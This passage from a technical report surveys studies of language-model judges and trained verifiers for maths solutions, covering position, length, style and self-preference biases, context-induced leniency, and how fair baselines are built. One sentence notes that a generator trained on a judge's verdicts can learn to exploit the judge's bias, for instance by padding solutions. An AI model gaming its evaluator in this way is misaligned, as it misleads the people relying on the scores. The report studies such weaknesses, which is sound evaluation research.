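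A judge that gives different verdicts when asked twice about the same solution is inconsistent, but it is biased only if its verdicts tend to favour one of two equally correct versions. If a judge accepts both versions of a wrong solution, it cannot find the error.

Bias is hard to separate from other errors in practice. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on pairs that the judge originally judged correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count. But some of those correct verdicts were lucky guesses, which may change for no particular reason. Having the judge evaluate the unaltered version a second time shows how often verdicts change without any reformatting. If 12% of correct verdicts change after reformatting and 8% change on a plain repeat, only about four percentage points are due to the formatting.

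*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) and *BiasScope* (2026) use "bias" more broadly and include "fallacy oversight", the tendency to overlook bad reasoning behind a right conclusion. Under the definition above, fallacy oversight is a missed error rather than a bias, because the bad reasoning makes the argument unsound. Overruling a reference answer is also a separate problem, since the reference determines which verdict is correct.

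### Why bias matters more than noise

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 15% of incorrect ones. It marks 10,000 solutions from each of two generators, A and B, and A is slightly better. In the last row, B's solutions are longer and the judge is biased towards longer solutions, so it accepts 25% of B's incorrect ones.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 6,000 | 5,700 |
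| Accepted by the unbiased judge | 6,000 | 5,775 |
| Accepted by the biased judge | 6,000 | 6,205 |

The unbiased judge makes many errors but still ranks A first, because its error rates are the same for both generators and chance variation mostly cancels over 10,000 problems. The biased judge wrongly ranks B first, and a larger test would only make that ranking look more certain.

Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't remove a bias. If a judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong solution because of its style, a majority vote over 15 independent verdicts accepts it 79% of the time. A generator trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the bias, for instance by padding its solutions. Bias distorts a ranking of generators less when it affects them all equally.

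### Order, length and style

The order of solutions can bias a judge only when it compares them, but length and style can also affect its verdict on a single solution. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests all three effects on 2,092 questions, each with a correct answer and a flawed one written by GPT-4o. Less than a third of the questions concern maths or science (356 grade-school maths problems and 300 college questions in biology, chemistry and physics). The rest cover medicine, law, logical fallacies and general knowledge.

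Seven judges evaluated each pair in both orders and in three versions: plain, rewritten in a more formal style, and with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. The first three columns show how often the verdict stayed the same after each change.

| % of pairs | Same after formal rewrite | Same after padding | Same after swapping order | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
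| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.3 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4 | 84.1 | 92.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 66.7 | 87.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.1 | 66.0 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 90.6 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 61.0 |

Padding had the largest effect on every judge. GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of the pairs, although the padding left the flaw in place. Some of the changes may be random, since a model's output can vary between runs even at settings meant to make it repeatable.

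Li and colleagues count a judge as robust only if it is correct both before and after the change. This criterion is useful for choosing a judge, but it mixes bias with ability. The last column shows that GPT-4o Mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of pairs, but was wrong both times on about a fifth of all pairs. The criterion counts those pairs as failures even though the order did not change the verdict.

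*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a position bias of at most 0.04 in each of five judges and suggests that better training has reduced this bias since earlier studies. A judge with a small average bias can still change many verdicts when the order changes, because it may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Order effects also matter more on difficult pairs. On the hard pairs in *JudgeBench*, GPT-4o Mini was correct in both orders 35.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.8%.

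Researchers can also estimate length bias without rewriting anything. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as

length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

This is simple to calculate, but the longer correct answers may be easier to judge for other reasons. Padding one answer avoids that problem. The same study, on judges of answers about images, shows how a bias can raise a test score. Its judges tended to prefer the more informative answer, and they were over 65% accurate on a test where that preference was misleading in 32% of pairs. When it was misleading in half of the pairs, they did only slightly better than chance.

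The formal rewrite seems to have little effect in the table, but both answers were rewritten, so neither gained an advantage. *Judging the Judges* compared plain-prose and markdown versions of the same content (markdown is a notation for headings, lists and bold type). Four of its five judges strongly preferred markdown, with biases between 0.40 and 0.76, while GPT-4o's bias was 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

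When two answers have the same content, neither choice is wrong, so the experiment shows how judges break ties. A judge that prefers headings might still reject a neatly formatted solution that contains a mistake. JudgeBench-Pro is a better test of whether bias can override correctness. *BiasScope* built it by adding bias-triggering features to response pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 46.8 points less accurate on its reasoning questions than on those in the original *JudgeBench*, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both. The two sets don't contain exactly the same pairs, so harder questions may account for part of Haiku's drop.

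### Missing conditions

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tests judges under eight conditions. Three are order, length and style. Four are types of error that GPT-4o inserted into the flawed answers: a made-up fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim and an omission. The eighth is whether the judge's explanation of a correct verdict identifies the actual error. The inserted errors test ability rather than bias, but they show how an overall score can hide a weakness.

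Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall on 245 hard pairs, at 89.7%. It scored only 59.2% on omissions, where the flawed answer left out a necessary condition, such as requiring x to be nonzero before dividing by it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall (80.5%) but better on omissions (70.5%).

The researchers had chosen these pairs because at least one of the seven judges got them wrong, which exaggerates the judges' weaknesses. On the full set, Sonnet judged 86% of omissions correctly. To avoid this bias, the researchers built another hard set of 139 pairs without selecting for the judges' mistakes. Sonnet was again the best overall, at 76.3%, but scored only 36.7% on the 30 omissions and no longer differed from Haiku on them. Llama 3.3 70B, the third-weakest judge overall, did best on omissions, at 56.7%.

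Sonnet's score of 36.7% is worse than guessing, so something must have led it to pick the answers labelled as worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had made the pairs harder by adding a small flaw to each better answer and some true statements to each worse one. An expert might disagree with some of the labels too. The omission scores pool all six subjects, so they can't show how often these judges would overlook a missing condition in a mathematical argument.

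### Favouring the better model

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used eight open models as both generators and judges on three sets of maths problems. Each judge saw two solutions and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. When exactly one was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the correct solution. The best judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger generator was right, but judges were often correct less than 20% of the time when the weaker one was right.

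Stephan and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to style. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word frequencies or sequences of parts of speech, with no information about whether the mathematics was right. The classifiers correctly predicted roughly 70–75% of verdicts.

This is weaker evidence of a style bias than it may seem. Style can reveal which model wrote a solution, and some models are right more often than others, so such a classifier could also predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts. The low accuracy when only the weaker generator was right may also be because the judge found those problems difficult, as the stronger model failed on them too. Zhou and colleagues later confirmed that judges accept many of the mistakes strong generators make, but they attribute this to the mistakes being more coherent and harder to spot.

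A judge biased towards better models can still rank them correctly. The large judges consistently chose more solutions from the stronger of two generators, and even the small ones did so in over 90% of pairings. The bias is more harmful when the judge has to choose a solution to use. On average, the solutions judges chose were less than one percentage point more accurate than the better generator's own. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote over the three answers usually worked better.

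### Self-preference

A model that solves problems well should often prefer its own solutions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore separated justified from unjustified self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven judges compared their own solutions with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks, with each pair shown in both orders.

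Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs of maths solutions, one its own and one from another model, where exactly one had the correct answer. When it preferred its own solution, it was right almost 97% of the time. But it also preferred its own solution in 86% of the cases where that solution was wrong. Both figures can be high because its own solution was seldom the wrong one. More capable judges were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but reasoning before the verdict made this less common.

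Qwen2.5-72B had failed to solve those problems, so it might have chosen any plausible wrong answer, and the 86% doesn't prove that it favours its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keeping the correct answer the same. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer more often than the replacement, the excess is evidence of self-preference.

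The table gives results for some of their judges. They average the probability a judge assigns to each choice instead of counting verdicts, so the figures differ from those of Chen and colleagues.

| | Maths: chose own wrong answer (%) | Maths: excess (points) | Multiple choice: chose own wrong answer (%) | Multiple choice: excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
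| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 | −2.8 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the apparent self-preference in maths disappeared. Seven of the 11 judges showed none above the baseline (the paper's text gives five, but its table lists seven). Qwen2.5-72B exceeded the baseline by 20 points, but on only 20 examples. More of the self-preference remained on the multiple-choice questions. Across all nine datasets, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

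The correction also changed which models look most biased. In coding, Qwen2.5-72B was among the least biased judges before the correction and the most biased after it. Reasoning before the verdict no longer reliably reduced the bias, and on some tasks the Qwen judges became more biased.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake while judging. Another model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake, which the judge can recognise. Roytburg and colleagues tested this using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining excess.

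Newer judges still show self-preference, at least in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge it tested, but its size depended on the measure. Terra, a GPT judge, had the most negative bias when scoring its own answers, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers generously but ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers, because those it wrote were much weaker. Neither measure alone is enough to compare judges, since win rates also reflect answer quality.

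### Judging solutions from the same family

A judge might also favour solutions from related models, which often share training data and methods. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted base models, which have learned only to continue text, as separate families from the versions with further training. The nine datasets comprised:

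- two sets of maths problems, one at grade-school level and one from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)
- three generated tasks: Sudoku, 4×4 matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions
- four sets of questions on common sense, graduate-level science, college science and maths, and social science

The prompt described each solution as a student's, so the judge wasn't told which model had written it. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only accepted solutions, was smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger for solutions from the same family, and largest for solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

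Reasoning training strengthened this pattern. The training improved solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for the Qwen2.5 models and by 35.4% for the Qwen3 models. Trained models accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from judging themselves, but they became more useful as judges of solutions from other model families.

Lu and colleagues think judges are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. They converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors and measured how similar each judge's solutions were to each generator's. The more similar they were, the more wrong solutions the judge accepted. Across families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain.

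Their alternative explanation for the small gains from self-judging is that recent models already check their work while solving. Phrases that suggest checking also appeared in 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions. A second check by the same model may find little, because the remaining mistakes are the ones it missed the first time.

This explanation is plausible, although a phrase like "wait" doesn't show that the model checked anything carefully. But it explains little unless related models also miss the same mistakes. A solution has been through the same self-check whichever model judges it, and judges from other families still improved the results. Shared mistakes could also produce the similarity effect even if judges don't prefer familiar-looking solutions.

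The strength of the generator may matter too. A better solver that judges its own work is also judging a better generator, whose mistakes are harder to find and whose answers leave less room for improvement.

When judging other families, by contrast, strong and weak judges face a similar mix of generators. Comparing self-judging with judging other families therefore confounds how closely the judge and generator are related with how good the generator is. A cleaner test would keep the generator fixed and compare a judge from its family with an equally able judge from another. Choosing a judge from another family is still a sensible precaution, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

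The gains also varied with the type of task. They were higher on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two sets of maths problems than on the graduate-level science questions and matrix multiplication. The obvious way to check a matrix multiplication is to do the whole calculation again.

### The effect of an earlier conversation

Many systems ask a model to find and then repair errors in a solution, and may continue with the next solution in the same conversation. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found that the earlier work can affect later verdicts. The study used correct and faulty maths solutions from *ProcessBench*. Before judging a solution, the model saw a conversation in which it had already checked and repaired a solution to a different problem. For comparison, it saw an equally long conversation about something else. The judging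 request was identical in both cases.

The three judges were Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B. With each of five prompt wordings, all three rejected fewer correct solutions after the earlier repair. The false rejection rate fell by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points.

A lower false rejection rate can mean that the judge has become better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, or merely more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri distinguish these with two measures from signal detection theory. If FRR is the false rejection rate, they are

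d′ = z(TNR) − z(FRR)

c = −½ [z(TNR) + z(FRR)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at separating the two kinds of solution. A higher c means it is less inclined to reject anything.

With one wording and no earlier conversation, Ministral rejected 96.9% of faulty solutions and 69.1% of correct ones. After the earlier repair, those rates fell to 95.7% and 62.6%. The judge became more lenient, with c rising from −1.18 to −1.02, but hardly any better at separating correct from faulty solutions, with d′ going from 1.37 to 1.40. The change in c was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and wording, and the change in d′ was significant in none, although the test could have missed small improvements.

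The leniency helped here because the judges had been too strict. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, though only six of the increases were significant. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false rejections and found that 41 were plainly wrong, while most of the others reflected a stricter but defensible reading. The same shift would worsen a judge that was already too lenient.

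Ministral became even more lenient after finding an error. With all five wordings, it rejected fewer correct solutions when the earlier solution had contained a real error than when it had been correct. The evidence from the two Qwen models was weaker. No single part of the earlier conversation explained the effect in all three models.

When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, they rejected only about 6% of correct solutions to begin with. The earlier repair lowered this rate by just over one percentage point compared with the unrelated conversation, and balanced accuracy no longer rose. The effect was also absent in Gemma-4-31B, which rejected slightly more correct solutions after an earlier repair. It was one of two Gemma models excluded from the main study because their verdicts barely responded to instructions to be strict or lenient.

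A judge validated on separate solutions may therefore have a different TPR and TNR when it grades many solutions in one conversation. Starting a new conversation for each solution avoids the problem. If the judge needs the earlier conversation, its accuracy should be measured with it included.

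## Prompted judges as baselines for trained verifiers

Researchers who introduce a trained verifier usually report that it beats a prompted judge. This can mean that the training worked. But a judge's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt and settings, so it can also mean that the judge had a poor prompt. To show that training helped, a comparison has to hold five things fixed:

- The base model. If the verifier started from one model and the judge is another, the gap between them mixes the effect of training with a difference in ability.
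- Prompt effort. Researchers routinely tune a verifier's training settings on validation data, and the judge's prompt deserves the same care.
- Tokens. A verifier that averages 32 attempts should face a judge that also gets 32.
- Output parsing. Some judges reach the right verdict but write it in the wrong format. Counting those cases as errors measures obedience to the format.
- Test data. A verifier trained on the same kind of problem as the test set, or on solutions by the same generator, has an advantage that may disappear elsewhere.

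The source of the test labels also matters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that an evaluation becomes circular if the judge that supplies the training reward and the judge that measures the improvement come from the same family. It recommends measuring the improvement with an unrelated judge, a sample labelled by people, or something a program can check.

Someone choosing a tool needs to know whether a trained verifier beats the best judge they could run for the same money, even if the two have different base models. A small trained verifier can easily beat its own untrained base model and still lose to a larger model that anyone can rent.

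### Discriminative and generative verifiers

A discriminative verifier is a classifier. It reads a problem and a solution and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct, without writing any explanation. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, often after a written check of the solution. (Other verifiers predict correctness from a model's internal activations.)

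*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) includes a word problem on which a discriminative and a generative verifier disagree. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The candidate solution treats $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and gives Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

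Process reward models are verifiers that score each step of a solution. Most steps in their training data are correct, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Bruss, Bedi and Huang, 2026) finds that standard training on such unbalanced data makes discriminative models give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. Training on comparisons between right and wrong steps reduced false acceptances by 22% on one benchmark. Prompted judges can also be too lenient, so neither approach has an obvious advantage.

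### GenRM

Zhang and colleagues' method, GenRM, dates from 2024. In its simplest form, they fine-tune a model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution)

A second version, GenRM-CoT, first writes a rationale, which is a step-by-step check of the solution. Because one rationale may contain mistakes, the verifier writes K of them, usually 32, and averages the results:

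score = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale i)

The paper calls this majority voting, but it averages the probabilities, which keeps information that a vote would discard. Suppose three rationales give one solution probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and another solution 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. A majority vote accepts both. The averages are 0.65 and 0.94, so the second solution ranks higher.

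For maths, Zhang and colleagues used about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and they kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones. Gemini also wrote the rationales after being shown a solution that reached the right answer, and they discarded rationales that ended in the wrong verdict. A verifier based on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model selected a correct solution to 91.7% of test problems when Gemini had seen such a solution while writing the rationales, compared with 87.8% when it had not. Also training the verifier to write correct solutions made it better at checking.

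The paper's headline results come from having the verifier choose the best of 16 or 32 solutions:

| Problems solved (%) | One attempt | Best solution chosen by GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Two word-manipulation tasks | 5.0 | 45.3 |
| GSM8K | 73.0 | 93.4 |
| 500 problems from MATH, a harder set | 28.0 | 44.6 |

The middle column is the generator's accuracy with no verifier or judge. The gains of 17 to 40 points therefore measure the benefit of choosing among many solutions with GenRM-CoT instead of taking the first one. They don't show how much better GenRM-CoT is than a prompted judge.

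GenRM-CoT's gains over a discriminative verifier are much smaller. When trained only on grade-school problems, GenRM-CoT led by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics, 1.3 on high-school mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. On the MATH problems, it needed about five solutions to match the discriminative verifier's performance with 32.

GenRM-CoT also beat a prompted judge, but the comparison controlled for only some of the differences between them. On the word tasks, both used the same small model, Gemma-2B. But the verifier trained on program-written rationales, which taught it an exact checking procedure, such as comparing each letter of the answer with the last letter of the corresponding word. A judge prompted with that procedure would have been a useful second baseline.

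On maths, Zhang and colleagues compared their trained Gemma verifiers with a more capable prompted judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and gave both the same number of attempts. This makes the verifier's win more impressive, but other conditions favoured it. The judge had a short prompt to grade as a maths teacher and used a majority vote over its verdicts, while the verifier averaged probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Pro had also written both the training solutions and the GSM8K test solutions, so the verifier had already seen thousands of that model's typical mistakes. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a small model a better checker than a larger 2023 model with a plain prompt.

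### ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, came closer to a fair comparison by using the same base model for the judge and the verifier. To build their verifier, ThinkPRM, they started with PRM800K, a set of maths solutions in which people had labelled each step. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to check the solutions step by step, and kept a written check only if it met three conditions:

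1. It had a readable verdict for every step.
2. All its verdicts matched the human labels.
3. It was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

Four reasoning models were fine-tuned on 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 labelled steps. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on one GPU. The resulting verifier outperformed a discriminative verifier trained from the same base model on about 712,000 step labels.

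The table compares each model before and after training, on 2,000 solutions from the two hardest parts of *ProcessBench*. Khalifa and colleagues also tried other judge prompts on the two largest models. The middle column shows the results for the best of these prompts, which tells the judge to find the first wrong step before giving its verdict. Each cell lists the F1 on OlympiadBench, then on Omni-MATH.

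| | Judge, original prompt | Judge, best prompt | ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 / 5.4 | – | 76.3 / 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 / 45.7 | – | 73.4 / 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 / 67.8 | 77.7 / 76.6 | 87.3 / 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 / 55.5 | 65.4 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 73.2 |

In the paper, random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7. A coin toss would score 50 on the harmonic mean that *ProcessBench* normally uses, so the paper seems to use an ordinary F1 for yes-or-no verdicts instead. Its scores are probably not comparable with other results on that benchmark.

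The smallest model gained 70 points, but its judge barely worked as a baseline. More than half of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and guessing on the rest would have scored well above the 5 it got. The trained 1.5B model also beat the trained 7B model and QwQ, both larger, so the trained scores must depend partly on how well each fine-tuning run went. Khalifa and colleagues did find QwQ hard to train with the less resource-intensive method they used for the larger models.

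Changing a few words in the judge's prompt could shift its F1 by 3 to 4 points, and switching to a different kind of prompt had a much larger effect. The best prompt closed a third to a half of the gap between the 14B model and ThinkPRM, and two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap between QwQ and ThinkPRM. A third prompt, which asked for a verdict on every step, lowered QwQ's performance almost to chance. Choosing the best of three prompts after seeing the test scores slightly overstates the judge's performance, but if Khalifa and colleagues had reported only the original prompt, the benefit of training would have looked much larger than it was.

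### Better checking or better formatting?

With the original prompt, 13% to 19% of the 14B judge's outputs were invalid, compared with 2.3% after training. Some invalid outputs had a verdict in the wrong format, for example because the judge had solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Others never reached a verdict. In one case, QwQ kept repeating the same confused line while checking a simple calculation with f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2).

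Invalid outputs alone can produce a large gap between a prompted judge and a trained verifier. Suppose a judge gives no valid verdict on 15% of solutions and is right about 90% of the others. If invalid outputs count as errors, its accuracy is 76.5%. A verifier that is no better at checking but always gives a verdict would score 90%. That 13.5-point gap is close to ThinkPRM's 14.5-point lead over the 14B judge with the original prompt on OlympiadBench. The real effect is probably smaller, because judges presumably fail to give a valid verdict most often on solutions that are hard to check.

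QwQ's results suggest that training can also improve the verdicts themselves. On OlympiadBench, its F1 rose by 22.5 points even though its share of invalid outputs also rose, from 7.9% to 15.1%, so better formatting can't explain the gain. But the better prompt alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain, so much of the improvement may have come from making the model check each step before giving a verdict.

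Fewer invalid outputs can reflect a better ability to reach a verdict, not just better formatting. The 14B judge's correct checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while its incorrect ones were often between 7,000 and 8,000, close to the limit. ThinkPRM was trained on short checks and usually stopped within 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues also tested larger budgets on 200 Omni-MATH solutions, making both models re-examine their work with prompts such as "Did I miss something?" The judge's score fell once it had used more than 16,000 tokens, and ThinkPRM led by 7.2% at an equal budget. With only 200 solutions, the size of that lead is uncertain.

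Some of these problems can be fixed without training. When ThinkPRM ranks solutions, the program lets it write up to 8,192 tokens, then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The same method would get a verdict from a judge stuck in a loop. A comparison that used this method for both models, and the best prompt for the judge, would better estimate how much training improves checking.

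ThinkPRM's results outside maths don't show that training beats prompting there. At choosing among candidate solutions, ThinkPRM beat the discriminative verifier by 8% on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The text gives no figures for the prompted judge on either task. Training on more maths may even make a verifier worse at other subjects. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, it improved on maths but got worse on the other subjects.

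*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a verifier trained without human step labels beat a prompted judge on every part of *ProcessBench*, by margins ranging from 8 F1 points on GSM8K to 14 on OlympiadBench. It describes the training as distilling a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions. If so, the model already had much of the necessary ability, and prompting it to judge did not fully use that ability.

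### Reading the whole score

A judge's score also discards information. When rating a solution from 1 to 5, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, but an ordinary judge reports only one. Suppose the model gives one solution a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. Both get a 5, even though their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9.

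Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use this expected score in place of the single one:

expected score = Σ P(score g) × g

LLM-as-a-Verifier needs no training, so it is a judge in this report's terms, despite its name. The model is given two solutions together and scores each on a 20-point scale, using letters instead of numbers so that each score is a single token. The method can also average scores over repeated attempts and separate criteria.

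Kwok and colleagues tested the expected score mainly on Terminal-Bench, where AI agents complete tasks on a computer's command line. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the ordinary judge gave the same score to a successful and a failed attempt in 26.7% of comparisons. The expected score produced no ties, and a single expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs with a single expected score, nearly matching the 74.9% that the stronger and much newer GPT-5.5 reached with a single ordinary score.

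One pair of attempts shows what breaking the ties can do. Kwok and colleagues compared the two attempts 100 times with each method:

| | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge is right 12% of the time if ties count as failures and 56% of the time if a coin toss breaks them. The expected score does better either way, but how much better depends heavily on how ties are treated. The ordinary judge also never preferred the wrong attempt, which would matter if ties could be sent to a person.

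The choice of score can decide whether a trained model appears to beat a prompted one. On a test with pairs of robot videos, a prompted Qwen 3.6 35B was right 70.8% of the time with ordinary scores. RoboReward-8B, a model trained on about 45,000 robot recordings, reached 81.4%, more than ten points higher. With a single expected score, the prompted model matched it at 81.5%, and with the average of eight it reached 87.4%. The base models differ in size, so this doesn't show that training was useless. Using averaged expected scores also helped RoboReward-8B, reducing its average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

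The evidence on maths is thinner. Kwok and colleagues chose among sampled solutions to problems from AIME and from HMMT, another competition:

| Problems solved (%) | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Judge scoring each solution separately | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| Earlier method that compares pairs | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 90.0 | 73.3 |

LLM-as-a-Verifier clearly beat the judge that scored solutions separately, but it also compared solutions in pairs and used twice the judging budget. It gained four points on AIME and nothing on HMMT over the earlier pairwise method, which had a larger budget. AIME has 30 problems a year, so four points is about one problem if the test covered a single year. Most of the improvement on HMMT may therefore have come from comparing solutions in pairs.

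A fair baseline for GenRM and ThinkPRM should use the judge's probabilities whenever the verifier uses its own. Probabilities help break ties, which matter only when the task is to choose among solutions. For a verdict on a single solution, they let researchers adjust the threshold for accepting it. A judge that accepts too many wrong solutions may separate right from wrong quite well with a higher threshold, which researchers can set using a small labelled sample.

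Many companies don't reveal these probabilities for their best models. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write its reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and assign the score. With a single attempt, this method was right 80.1% of the time, about five percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's own scores. Averaging 16 attempts narrowed the difference to about two points.

### Whether a better judge erases the lead

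Mahdavi and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether better prompting can replace training. They trained the Qwen3 model they had used to judge proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human label on a proof from the Open Proof Corpus. Under their strict prompt, the judge had to look for every gap, while their default prompt was more lenient. The table also includes GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that they didn't train. Correct proofs are the positive class for F1, and each result uses a majority vote over five verdicts.

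| | F1, ProofArena | F1, ProofBench | Tokens per verdict, ProofArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, default prompt | 37.2 | 54.8 | 6,327 |
| Qwen3-30B, strict prompt | 69.3 | 64.3 | 8,503 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained, default prompt | 68.8 | 69.7 | 5,271 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, default prompt | 63.1 | 76.0 | 16,807 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strict prompt | 60.9 | 41.0 | 15,599 |

On ProofArena, training appears to add more than 31 points over the default prompt but nothing over the strict prompt. The default prompt was a particularly poor baseline because it told the judge to accept proofs worth 5 points out of 7, while the ProofBench labels, for example, require at least 6. On ProofBench, the trained model still led the strict prompt by about five points.

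Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mainly taught the model to be stricter and to notice missing justifications, and did little to improve its understanding of the mathematics. Their test on problems with final answers supports this. Of the solutions the model accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The share of solutions with right answers that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. Some of the ones it rejected may have had faulty reasoning, but if the model had become much better at mathematics, right answers should have made up a larger share of the solutions it accepted.

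Training still had practical advantages. The trained model used 38% fewer tokens per verdict than the untrained one with the strict prompt, and it was less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Its F1 on ProofArena was 65.4 with the strict prompt, only about three points lower than with the default prompt. Finding the right prompt for an untrained judge takes labelled proofs, and that prompt may not work for another model. The strict prompt that helped Qwen3 cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on ProofBench from 76.0 to 41.0.

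Even a stronger prompted judge does not always beat a trained verifier. GPT-OSS-120B beat the trained Qwen3 by six points on ProofBench but lost by almost six on ProofArena with the same prompt. Two lightly reworded versions of the strict prompt raised its ProofArena score to between 69 and 70, level with the trained model, but it used more than twice as many tokens. On the Open Proof Corpus, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, the same as OpenAI's o4-mini and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4%. However, the training and test proofs came from the same collection, so the model may also have learned to use its superficial cues, such as the rows of dashes.

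Trained verifiers have lost much of their lead over prompted judges at matching final answers. In the 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, only systems that could run code beat GPT-5.4 Mini with a plain prompt.

Comparing a trained verifier with several prompted judges is more informative than comparing it with one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests trained judges as a source of training rewards and compares them with prompted models from Qwen-1.7B to GPT-OSS-120B. A trained verifier that beats its own base model but only matches a much larger judge may still be worth using because it costs less to run.

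## What judging costs

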